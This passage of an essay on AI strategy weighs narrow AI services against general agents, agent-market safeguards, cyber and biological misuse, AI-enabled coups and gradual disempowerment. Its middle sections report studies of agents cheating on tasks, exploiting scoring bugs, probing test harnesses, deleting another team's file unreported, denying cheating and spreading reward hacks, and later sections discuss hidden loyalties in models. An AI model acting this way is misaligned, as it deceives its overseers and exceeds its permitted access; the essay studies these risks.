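Suppose, using the same illustrative numbers, that a world with general agents has a 50% risk of catastrophe and a world that sticks to services has a 5% risk. Steering from the first to the second would remove 45 percentage points of risk. A steering effort would need about an 11% chance of success to do as much good as the research that removes 5 points. Few funders could honestly claim an 11% chance of changing the course of the whole AI industry. If services only delay agents by a few years, the gain is smaller and the required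 chance of success is higher.

### General ability from many limited agents

General ability might also arrive without anyone choosing between services and agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", in which many limited agents pass work to one another until the group can do nearly anything, though no single agent can. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report: one coordinates, one finds news and company filings, one extracts the figures, and one runs code to analyse the trends.

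This resembles Drexler's collection, except that nobody has to plan it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think ordinary economics could produce it. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so firms buy cheaper specialists that are good enough. Standard communication protocols then let agents from different companies find and use each other. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to emerge. If connecting them costs almost nothing, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. A better coordinating program could also cause a sudden jump in ability, even if the agents themselves don't improve.

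The hypothesis was probably more plausible in 2025, when most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Individual models have become much broader since then, so one of them may become a general agent before any patchwork does. But groups can still do more than their members can alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 together reached milestones that they couldn't have reached individually.

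A patchwork would be hard to recognize because there would be no single system to test. Someone who measured only the breadth of individual systems would probably conclude that general AI was still some way off. The patchwork might include people, if the agents set the objectives and hired humans for narrow jobs such as physical work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

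Their main proposal is to regulate the market in which agents deal with one another. Safety standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation would support it.

| Market rule | How it would work | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Agents work in a closed environment, and people check actions that affect the outside world | The agents are useful only if they affect the outside world, and people can't check millions of actions |
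| Identity | Each agent has a cryptographic identifier linked to its legal owner, and so do any agents it helps create | Agents outside the market escape the rule |
| Deposits | An agent puts up a bond before a high-stakes task and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence | Other agents may fool the overseer |
| Charges for harm | An agent pays a high fee to add text that is 95% redundant to a shared database, because this makes everyone's searches worse | Redundancy is sometimes useful |
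| Safety certificates | Certified agents can charge more, which helps to pay for slower and more expensive safety checks | It is hard to estimate the risks of complex tasks in advance |
| Circuit breakers | Activity slows or stops if, for example, agents start creating new agents unusually fast | A false alarm could interrupt important work |
| Compartments | An agent that runs code must go through a monitored gateway to reach one that holds data | Every gateway slows the work down |

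Tomašev and colleagues think such a system may be easier to govern than a single general agent, since regulators can observe transactions more easily than they can read a neural network. No single rule has to work perfectly, provided the rules mostly fail for different reasons. That is a big assumption, because if many of the agents and the AI overseer are copies of one model, they could all have the same weakness.

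### Do small tasks keep agents honest?

The services model and the market rules both work much better if limited agents behave well on limited tasks, but agents often don't. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

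In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's models. Rates were much higher for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), and ranged from 16.6% to 44.1% for four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Given the uncertainty (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), the exact ranking among the best models means little, but uncertainty can't explain the gap between the best and worst.

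All the models faced the same 25 scenarios, and the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. The differences must come mostly from the models and how their developers trained them. A bounded task clearly isn't enough to produce good behaviour, so narrow assignments are unlikely to make alignment unnecessary. The results are more encouraging for alignment research, since some developers have evidently got the cheating rate quite low.

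Some of this cheating may be closer to a mistake than to misalignment. In one of Faisal's scenarios, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Perhaps it misjudged what the user wanted, but ignorance doesn't explain many other cases well. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, although they showed awareness that users didn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute later caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it.

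Drexler could fairly object that none of these systems is a service in his sense, because they are general models temporarily doing small jobs with access to files and tools. A translation system that can only output text can't delete another team's work. He was also mainly concerned with agents that pursue long-range plans, and an agent that fakes a test result to finish its task is not obviously doing that. So Gray Swan's results don't refute his original design, but they do refute the looser idea that giving a general model a narrow job, as many companies now do in their products, provides the same safety.

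How developers impose limits also matters. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and in four the instructions made cheating more common. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. Models can disobey an instruction, so Drexler wanted developers to restrict access and make the forbidden behaviour impossible. But they would have to restrict access to everything a model could use to cheat, including the systems that run the test.

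Groups of agents pose a further problem for the market rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any work by teammates. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on new problems with no shared work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

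This is a problem for deposits and AI overseers, which work by catching bad behaviour after it happens. If other agents can see the rejected attempt, catching it may also give them the idea. Vaid's results fit better with compartments and with a less prominent part of Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, under which only vetted overseers and monitoring systems could read shared reports of vulnerabilities and incidents. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so who can see whose work probably matters a great deal.

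### Speeding up some tools, or holding back agents

Forethought wants to influence the order mostly by accelerating technologies that contribute little to superintelligence. It considers the silent intelligence explosion unusually dangerous because superintelligence would arrive before people had better tools for dealing with it. If that path is likely but not inevitable, funders could try to avoid it by paying to develop these technologies or helping them spread. Forethought's main candidates are tools that help people reason, forecast and coordinate, along with infrastructure for automating safety work reliably.

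It also argues that early changes are a good target for people working now. People in the future can work on later problems, probably with a lot of AI help, but only people working now can work on the first changes. Those changes are also easier to predict.

One objection to pushing for narrow services first is that tools for reasoning and coordination seem to need broad reasoning themselves. If a good forecasting assistant requires a nearly general model, it can't arrive long before general agents, and selling it may help to pay for them. Forethought would reply that existing systems are already close to good enough. This is more plausible now than when Forethought wrote in December 2025, because models have improved since then. The missing pieces are often a trustworthy product and people who use it, and a funder can help with both without making the underlying models more capable. For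 example, it could pay for a forecasting assistant for a health ministry, test the assistant against past crises and train officials to notice when it is wrong.

That project would be useful even if it had no effect on the order, so speeding up tools can be worthwhile with much less than an 11% chance of steering the industry. But a persuasive assistant with bad judgement would make the ministry worse at its job, so some of the money should go to measuring how good its advice is.

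Two proposals from 2025 would hold back agents directly. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with explicit probabilities, but would not act or pursue goals in the world. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's planned action is too dangerous to allow. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre saw the main danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wanted governments to stop developers from combining all three, partly by limiting computing power, and to encourage powerful tools instead.

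Gwern's argument applies to both Bengio's and Aguirre's proposals. A short program can turn a very good question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the next action and carrying that action out. This is less of a problem for Bengio's proposal, because a guardrail is useful even in a world that already has agents. Aguirre's depends on governments enforcing a limit that companies and rival states would have strong reasons to break. Ngo thought we shouldn't rely on that much global coordination. Drexler replied that AI services would make coordination and surveillance easier, if the political will existed. They might, but the surveillance would also risk concentrating power.

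### What planners can still change

It is too late to limit AI systems to giving advice. Vaid calls cooperating agents "pervasive" in fields from scientific research to finance and engineering. Persuading firms to give up agents they already use is much harder than discouraging a product that doesn't exist yet. A general agent still doesn't exist, so governments could in principle stop one from being built, but a private funder has little hope of doing this by promoting narrow services.

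Planners have more influence over how much freedom existing agents get. A hospital can let an agent draft prescriptions without letting it send them. A bank can give its agents separate accounts and keep them from reading each other's failed attempts. Large buyers, especially governments, could require such restrictions in their contracts and refuse models with high cheating rates. Based on Gray Swan's figures, the choice of model alone could make a very large difference, although a rate from 25 test scenarios may not hold in a hospital.

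Rules for how agents deal with each other also seem worth early attention. Tomašev and colleagues' proposals for identity, records and compartments will be easier to adopt while companies are still connecting their agents than after thousands of businesses depend on a system without them. Funders could pay for small trials, starting with narrow uses where a failure would do little harm, and include deliberate cheating to test whether the safeguards stop it from spreading.

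Pushing for narrow services has little effect on agents that developers keep for their own research. Those agents don't need customers, and they could be the first to become general. The push could therefore succeed across much of the economy without changing whether economic transformation or general AI comes first.

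## Preparing for misuse when powerful tools spread

People can misuse AI before the wider economy adopts it. A hospital that wants to use a new AI system needs a budget, a contract and trained staff, and may have to reorganise its wards, while a criminal needs only a laptop and access to a model. Kapoor and Narayanan forecast slow economic change, but they accept that attackers can skip the slow adoption process, so their forecast is no reason to expect misuse to develop slowly.

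Slow adoption may even make misuse worse, because defenders can't avoid the delays. Updating the software on thousands of hospital computers takes planning, testing, approval and some downtime. If criminals start using a new tool within weeks and the hospital takes a year to respond, it is exposed for most of that year.

### Restricting the model or strengthening the target

A planner can try to reduce misuse by restricting AI models or by protecting whatever people might use them to attack. Restrictions include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, keeping dangerous material out of its training data and limiting who can use it. Protections could include fixing flaws in a bank's software or, against biological weapons, checking who orders synthetic DNA.

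In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences should be downstream of the model, where an attacker tries to do the harm. They think refusals will always be unreliable, because a model often lacks the information to determine what its output is for. Suppose a criminal wants to trick employees into giving away their passwords. The criminal's software scans social media profiles, picks out people who reveal a lot about themselves, and uses a model to write each of them a persuasive email. Any of these steps could equally be part of a marketing campaign. Only the criminal's software combines them into an attack, and the model has no access to that software.

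Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training protect against phishing, whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor would still have models refuse harmful requests, as an obstacle for casual attackers. But they warn that a model that refuses to look for software flaws can't help defenders find them, while determined attackers can train their own models.

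This argument is strongest when an attacker splits the job into innocent-looking pieces. It is weaker when the attacker gives the whole job to an agent, because an agent told to break into a particular company's network has most of the context it needs to recognise an attack. Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, may therefore get better at spotting misuse as people delegate more. That doesn't help with open-weight models, which attackers can run unmonitored on their own computers.

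In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument, including that growth and employment so far look normal, but not their view of the risks. He asks what happens if AI is not a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan describe him as arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect, so past technologies are a poor guide and governments may have to keep some products off the market. This objection has some force against downstream defences, because defenders can't strengthen a target they haven't thought of.

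Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that restrictions can provide "a few months" at most, because widely available models are only that far behind the best ones, and that the urgent job is to use that time to prepare. They also noted that automated tools have for years been better than humans at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions can be painful. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines.

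The comparison with older tools is only partly reassuring. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks, but a person usually still has to work out how to turn the fault into an attack. AI can now do much of that work too.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence in cybersecurity

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, on the blog Windows on Theory, he explains that software is insecure partly because companies earn more from new features than from fixing old ones. If writing code becomes almost free, they can do both. AI could also help prove mathematically that important programs lack certain kinds of flaws.

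Barak's other reason is that AI agents could cheaply do the dull security work of installing updates, checking settings and watching the network at night. Many hospitals and city halls can't afford staff for this. He concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner, so he thinks speeding up defenders deserves at least as much effort as blocking attackers.

David Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is more pessimistic about the near future. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarizes his argument that attackers know at once whether a break-in has worked, and automated systems do well with clear feedback. Defenders often can't tell whether a measure worked, and have to try it on a live system. A bad update can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack, and the board can hold its own staff responsible for it.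 People therefore have to approve defensive actions, which slows the defense.

Barak and Chismon mostly discuss different periods, so both could be right. But Chismon's argument counts against the idea that small organisations can simply hand security to an agent. He suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judging other jobs partly by how far a mistake would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. By that standard, an agent might update a hospital's public website by itself but ask before changing the system that runs its scanners.

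### The attacks of autumn 2026

When Chismon wrote in September 2026, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using programs that direct an AI model through a whole break-in. Security professionals had designed these programs to test their own defences, and criminals combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

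The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more exhaustive. A forgotten password or unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years could turn up in minutes. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks were also noisy, and so fairly easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of where the defences should be. But organisations had been ignoring the same advice for years, which gives less reason to expect that people will build those defences.

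Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from about 10. The regulator had received 1,256 in the previous financial year.

These figures are weaker evidence about AI than they look. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports a belief that AI helped with many of the breaches, but the regulator's count doesn't separate those cases from the rest. Companies report a breach within days of discovering it, which may be long after it happened. One attack on a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers, though the count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. A fivefold rise in the daily rate is too large to dismiss,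 but it doesn't show that AI attacks rose fivefold.

The flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, show more clearly what AI added. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In August 2026 the security firm Calif exploited them with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). One of the two flaws depended on a request reaching PHP's memory limit at a precise moment, as *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) explains. PHP could then mistake half-finished data for valid data, which might let an outsider run code on the server.

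The repair took more than 10,000 lines of new code. For about ten weeks, a small group kept the flaws secret while the largest web hosts got the fixes first. In the last two days, details leaked onto forums and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes a broken embargo and websites that shut down as a precaution. Whittaker thinks the embargo "largely held". Both descriptions seem fair, since the secret lasted for most of the ten weeks but leaked before the end.

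The public fixes came out on 21 October. Attackers had made their first known attempts on 17 October, and mass activity began soon after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). The surge in Japan probably had another cause, since the regulator's count ended on 16 October, the day before those attempts. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP at all.

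No immediate wave of mass break-ins followed. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Perhaps it did, but the absence of such a wave is poor evidence of that, because the preparation may have prevented one. Whittaker credits both the early fixes and luck, since these flaws were hard to exploit. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left over from an incomplete October repair.

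### General models used as tools

In the attacks of 2026, Calif used a general model, and the criminals in the NCSC's account mostly did too. People chose the targets and the models did much of the work, so the models were tools in the ordinary sense, but they could also have written an essay or planned a holiday. The attacks therefore don't fit very well with the common view, which links misuse to the transformation-first order, in which many people have powerful narrow tools.

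Work by Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, suggests that hacking ability depends closely on general ability. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, and the rest probably came from getting better at programming and long tasks in general. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it further, perhaps on the material Moonshot removed.

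Removing the material was still worthwhile if it had little downside. But a developer can't remove most of the danger this way without also making the model a worse programmer, which few would accept.

Misuse can become serious before the economy has transformed and before anyone has a general agent. A funder who expects general agents to come first has no reason to skip work on misuse, since the systems developed along the way are already useful to criminals. A funder can also support this work without assuming that economic transformation will come first.

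### How long defenders have

The *adaptation window* is the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and its becoming widely available. Its value depends on what defenders get done in the meantime. Suppose a new model reveals a flaw in a million servers, a fix is ready the same day, and the share of servers without the fix halves every two months. The share still exposed when the window closes is

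exposed share = 0.5^(*w*/*h*),

where *w* is the length of the window and *h* is the halving time, both in months. A six-month window allows three halvings, which leaves 12.5% of the servers, or 125,000, exposed. A three-month window allows one and a half and leaves about 35%, or roughly 354,000.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag are close to these two cases. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. At seven months, about 9% of the servers would still be exposed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated a lag of about three months in early December.

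Epoch AI's estimate is more relevant to hacking because Epoch AI looked at cybersecurity, while Raschka used general benchmark scores. Raschka's three-month estimate is more up to date because it depends on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released a week after Epoch AI published its estimate. It seems sensible to plan for three months and treat any extra time as a bonus.

The window is shorter than either estimate for attackers who buy illegally resold access to a closed model, because they don't have to wait for an open one. The window can also be longer if a developer uses a new model to find flaws for some months before releasing it, because both lags start at public release.

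The assumptions about patching matter as much as the length of the window:

| Assumption about the fix | Exposed after 3 months | Exposed after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ready at once; unpatched share halves every two months | 35% | 12.5% |
| Ready at once; unpatched share halves every month | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Takes ten weeks to write; unpatched share then halves every two months | 78% | 28% |
| Ready at once; 10% of systems never get it, and the unpatched share of the rest halves every two months | 42% | 21% |

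Halving the patching time does as much good as doubling the window. This matters to a private funder, who has little influence over how quickly Chinese developers catch up but could pay for a team that updates software for several hundred schools. A secret kept for ten weeks, as the PHP one was, uses up most of a three-month window before most operators can install a fix. Funding the volunteers and small foundations that maintain such software could shorten that stage. Whittaker notes that PHP is getting more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same.

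Patching could also slow down when it is most urgent. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers many old flaws at once. A hospital that can install one urgent update in a week may need months to install forty.

The model leaves out how much damage each break-in does. Large hosts usually patch first, so the last 12.5% may contain few important websites, but it could also include the old machines that run a water plant. An attacker with a particular target cares only whether that target has patched.

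### Giving defenders access first

Developers can use the window deliberately by staging access. They give a capable model to defenders first, let them find and repair flaws, and make the dangerous abilities more widely available later or not at all. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an early version of its Mythos model for defensive work. Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

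This avoids part of the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raised about refusals. Anthropic has checked the organisation beforehand, so the model doesn't have to infer from one request whether a user is honest. The checks can fail, and an approved organisation may have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Each additional approved user raises the chance of a leak, so a developer has to weigh that risk against the benefit of faster repairs.

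Finding a software flaw protects nobody until operators install the fix. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. A public fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. An organisation that patches late could therefore be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, at least until a criminal would have found it independently.

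Staged access would work better if it included companies that look after software for many weak organisations. A firm that runs the computers of 200 small clinics could test a fix once and install it at all of them. Developers could also give open-source maintainers free use of their restricted models and money to pay people to review the results, since a long list of AI-generated bug reports is not much help to a maintainer with no spare time.

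### Biological weapons

Barak points out that a biological attacker needs materials as well as information, and has to make the weapon and spread it without anyone noticing, which helps to explain why such attacks are so rare. But he thinks information may be a bigger obstacle for biological weapons than for chemical or nuclear ones, because many people may be able to get the materials and equipment. He is less sure whether AI will favour attackers or defenders here than he is in cybersecurity.

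Defenders can intervene at several of the physical steps. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. Governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can try to misuse AI under supervision to find gaps in these checks. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend all three. They also stress that laboratory work takes practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. However, an AI assistant that can examine photographs of a failed experiment may weaken that obstacle.

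Other defences limit the damage after an attack. Barak lists early detection of new viruses, rapid vaccine production and better protective equipment. These would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so money spent on them would not be wasted if no attack came.

Restricting models is more attractive in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can often restore its computers from a backup after an attack, but deaths in an epidemic can't be reversed. Fewer people also need the most dangerous information for honest work. A request for help making a virus spread more easily is suspicious by itself, unlike a request for a persuasive email. Keeping such material out of training data might also work better than it did for Moonshot, if the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and depends less on general skills like programming.

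But Barak expects open models to improve until developers can't always block access to this information, and he sees refusals as a way to "buy time" for stronger defences. Biological defences take much longer to build than software patches take to install. If the gaps in DNA screening and virus detection halve every two years, which may be optimistic, then by the same formula as before, 84% of the gaps would remain at the end of a six-month window and 92% at the end of a three-month window.

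A planner can wait for a specific software flaw to appear before paying to patch it, but has to fund screening and detection before models gain a dangerous biological capability. Laboratories, sensors and vaccine factories need money years in advance, while the models still give an attacker little help. Restrictions also delay an attack while they last, and in biology even a few months' delay could be very valuable.

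## Keeping power dispersed and institutions under human control

Restricting a powerful model to approved users keeps it away from most criminals, but it also gives those users, and whoever approves them, abilities that nobody else has. A funder who supports such restrictions therefore has to consider what a company or government might do with a capability it keeps to itself.

In the worst case, a few people use AI to take over a country. But people could also lose control of their institutions without anyone planning it, if firms and governments gradually stopped needing them.

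### Coups with fewer accomplices

Even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to follow orders, officials to process arrests and technicians to keep the phones working, so a coup can fail because too many of these people refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader can replace people who might refuse with systems that obey only the leader.

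A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal plan needs *n* people, and each has an independent probability *p* of exposing it. Then

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each person involved in a secret plot independently has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 2,000 people has an 86% chance of being exposed, while one that needs 20 has a 2% chance. In practice people influence one another, so one refusal might lead to many more, or a public punishment might silence everyone. A plotter who needs only 20 people can also pick the most loyal ones, which lowers the chance of exposure further.

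Davidson and colleagues also worry about hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company, or an employee with access to the training process, could build systems that seem to serve their users but really serve that one person. An army might test such a system, find nothing wrong and put it in charge of its drones. Since AI systems help build their successors, a system with a hidden loyalty might pass it on.

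Exclusive access is dangerous even without hidden loyalties. A small group whose AI is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning or designing weapons might not have to break the law at first to gain power. A president with much better strategic advice than the opposition could win elections, discredit rivals and weaken the courts one step at a time, until nobody could stop an open seizure of power.

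Replacing a whole army and civil service would take very general AI and robots, but a leader only has to replace the people whose refusal would matter. In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak imagines a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", AI tax officials who would not leak or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. Their job would be fairly narrow. A system that hides its loyalty for years and recognises the right moment to act probably has to be general, but a weapon can be made to shut down on a secret command without general AI. Exclusive access to an AI with only one ability might also be enough to concentrate power, if that ability is breaking into the army's communications.

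One objection is that a plotter's opponents will have AI too. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, and several companies compete at the frontier. This is reassuring as long as a three-month lead makes little difference, but it would be less reassuring during an intelligence explosion, or if a government had reserved the best models for itself.

Another objection is that anyone plotting a coup with AI has to trust the AI. Models that cheat on ordinary office tasks are risky to rely on, so a sensible general might prefer human officers. But an ambitious leader might go ahead anyway, and misalignment could make that coup more dangerous, because the leader would have removed most of the people who could stop a misaligned system.

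The argument is also mostly theoretical. No army yet relies on robots enough for them to take a capital by themselves, and nobody knows how well a hidden loyalty would survive further training. The version with AI tax officials seems closer to happening, because governments already have the data and current models are best at office work.

### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also simply by doing necessary work. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence that comes from work may matter more than voting, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

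In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and around 60% of GDP goes to labour. Firms sell coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. A manager who disliked this could do little alone, because a firm that insisted that humans make its decisions would lose business to faster competitors.

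Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can neglect most citizens as long as it keeps the elite and the army loyal. AI could make this worse by replacing police officers and soldiers, and by predicting protests early enough for the government to prevent them.

The cultural part of the argument is more speculative. An idea that ruined the communities holding it used to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting idea could be. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, this limit no longer holds. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later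 bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

Redistribution, such as taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, could solve the economic problem but leave people politically powerless, because people who live on government payments have less leverage over the government than people whose taxes fund it. In Kulveit and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

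None of this requires a single general agent. The full outcome would require AI to outcompete people in nearly every role, but a collection of services like Drexler's could do that. A partial version could happen with less, since a government might stop depending on income tax once AI ran a few very profitable industries. No large economy is close to this yet. Even if AI caused all of America's 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, the government would still depend heavily on its taxpayers.

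Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts like this one leave out conflict. They include only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality people organise, and they may do so early, because they respond to what they expect AI to do as well as what it has done. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' fear of a collapse causes one. Barak similarly thinks a permanent underclass is untenable in a working democracy, since dislike of AI already unites voters of both American parties.

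This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline over the next few years, while people still have votes and employers still need them. It is weaker for later stages, because Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will by then have lost the means to resist. Conflict could also help an authoritarian who promises to protect people from AI.

Another objection is that people could ask well-aligned AI assistants to help them keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues like this idea and suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But an assistant can't solve a collective problem by advising individuals. It might tell a manager that replacing the staff is bad for humanity, but the manager would still have to match a competitor's prices.

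The comparison with oil has exceptions too. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. If the comparison is a good guide, strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its taxpayers, but it helps if they are in place before the new revenue arrives.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which a sudden event such as an AI takeover causes a catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones, in which many lesser harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In the main scenario that Jedlička summarises, these harms include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of several such problems rather than one event.

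A coup is a decisive risk, while gradual disempowerment is an accumulative one, although the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a final shock. The economy could keep growing while people lost control of it. The difference between the two risks affects when a funder has to act. A coup may give little warning, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Accumulating harms show up in statistics, but each one is easy to dismiss.

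Accumulative changes can also make a decisive one easier. If a ministry replaces half its staff with AI just to save money, fewer people remain who could refuse to help with a coup.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir built for the American military, is a good example of AI doing work that used to need many people. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Maven collects data from satellites, drones, radar and documents, and in 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. An operator picks one, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. These steps used to take eight or nine separate systems.

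In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the most efficient targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. The calculation above uses these two group sizes. This example did not involve a plot, but it shows that AI can cut the number of people needed for a military task by 99% even if it cannot do most other jobs.

Maven also uses general-purpose large language models to answer questions, read documents and find patterns. Anthropic supplied these models until 2026. An anonymous official quoted in a book on the project estimated that computer vision, a specialised tool, had made targeting ten times faster by itself, and that language models then made it five times faster again.

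The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, which according to CSIS was ten times what was possible before. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Planners had probably prepared many of the first targets in advance, so we can't infer from the pace how long anyone spent on each.

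On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By O'Connor's count, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a New York Times report that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

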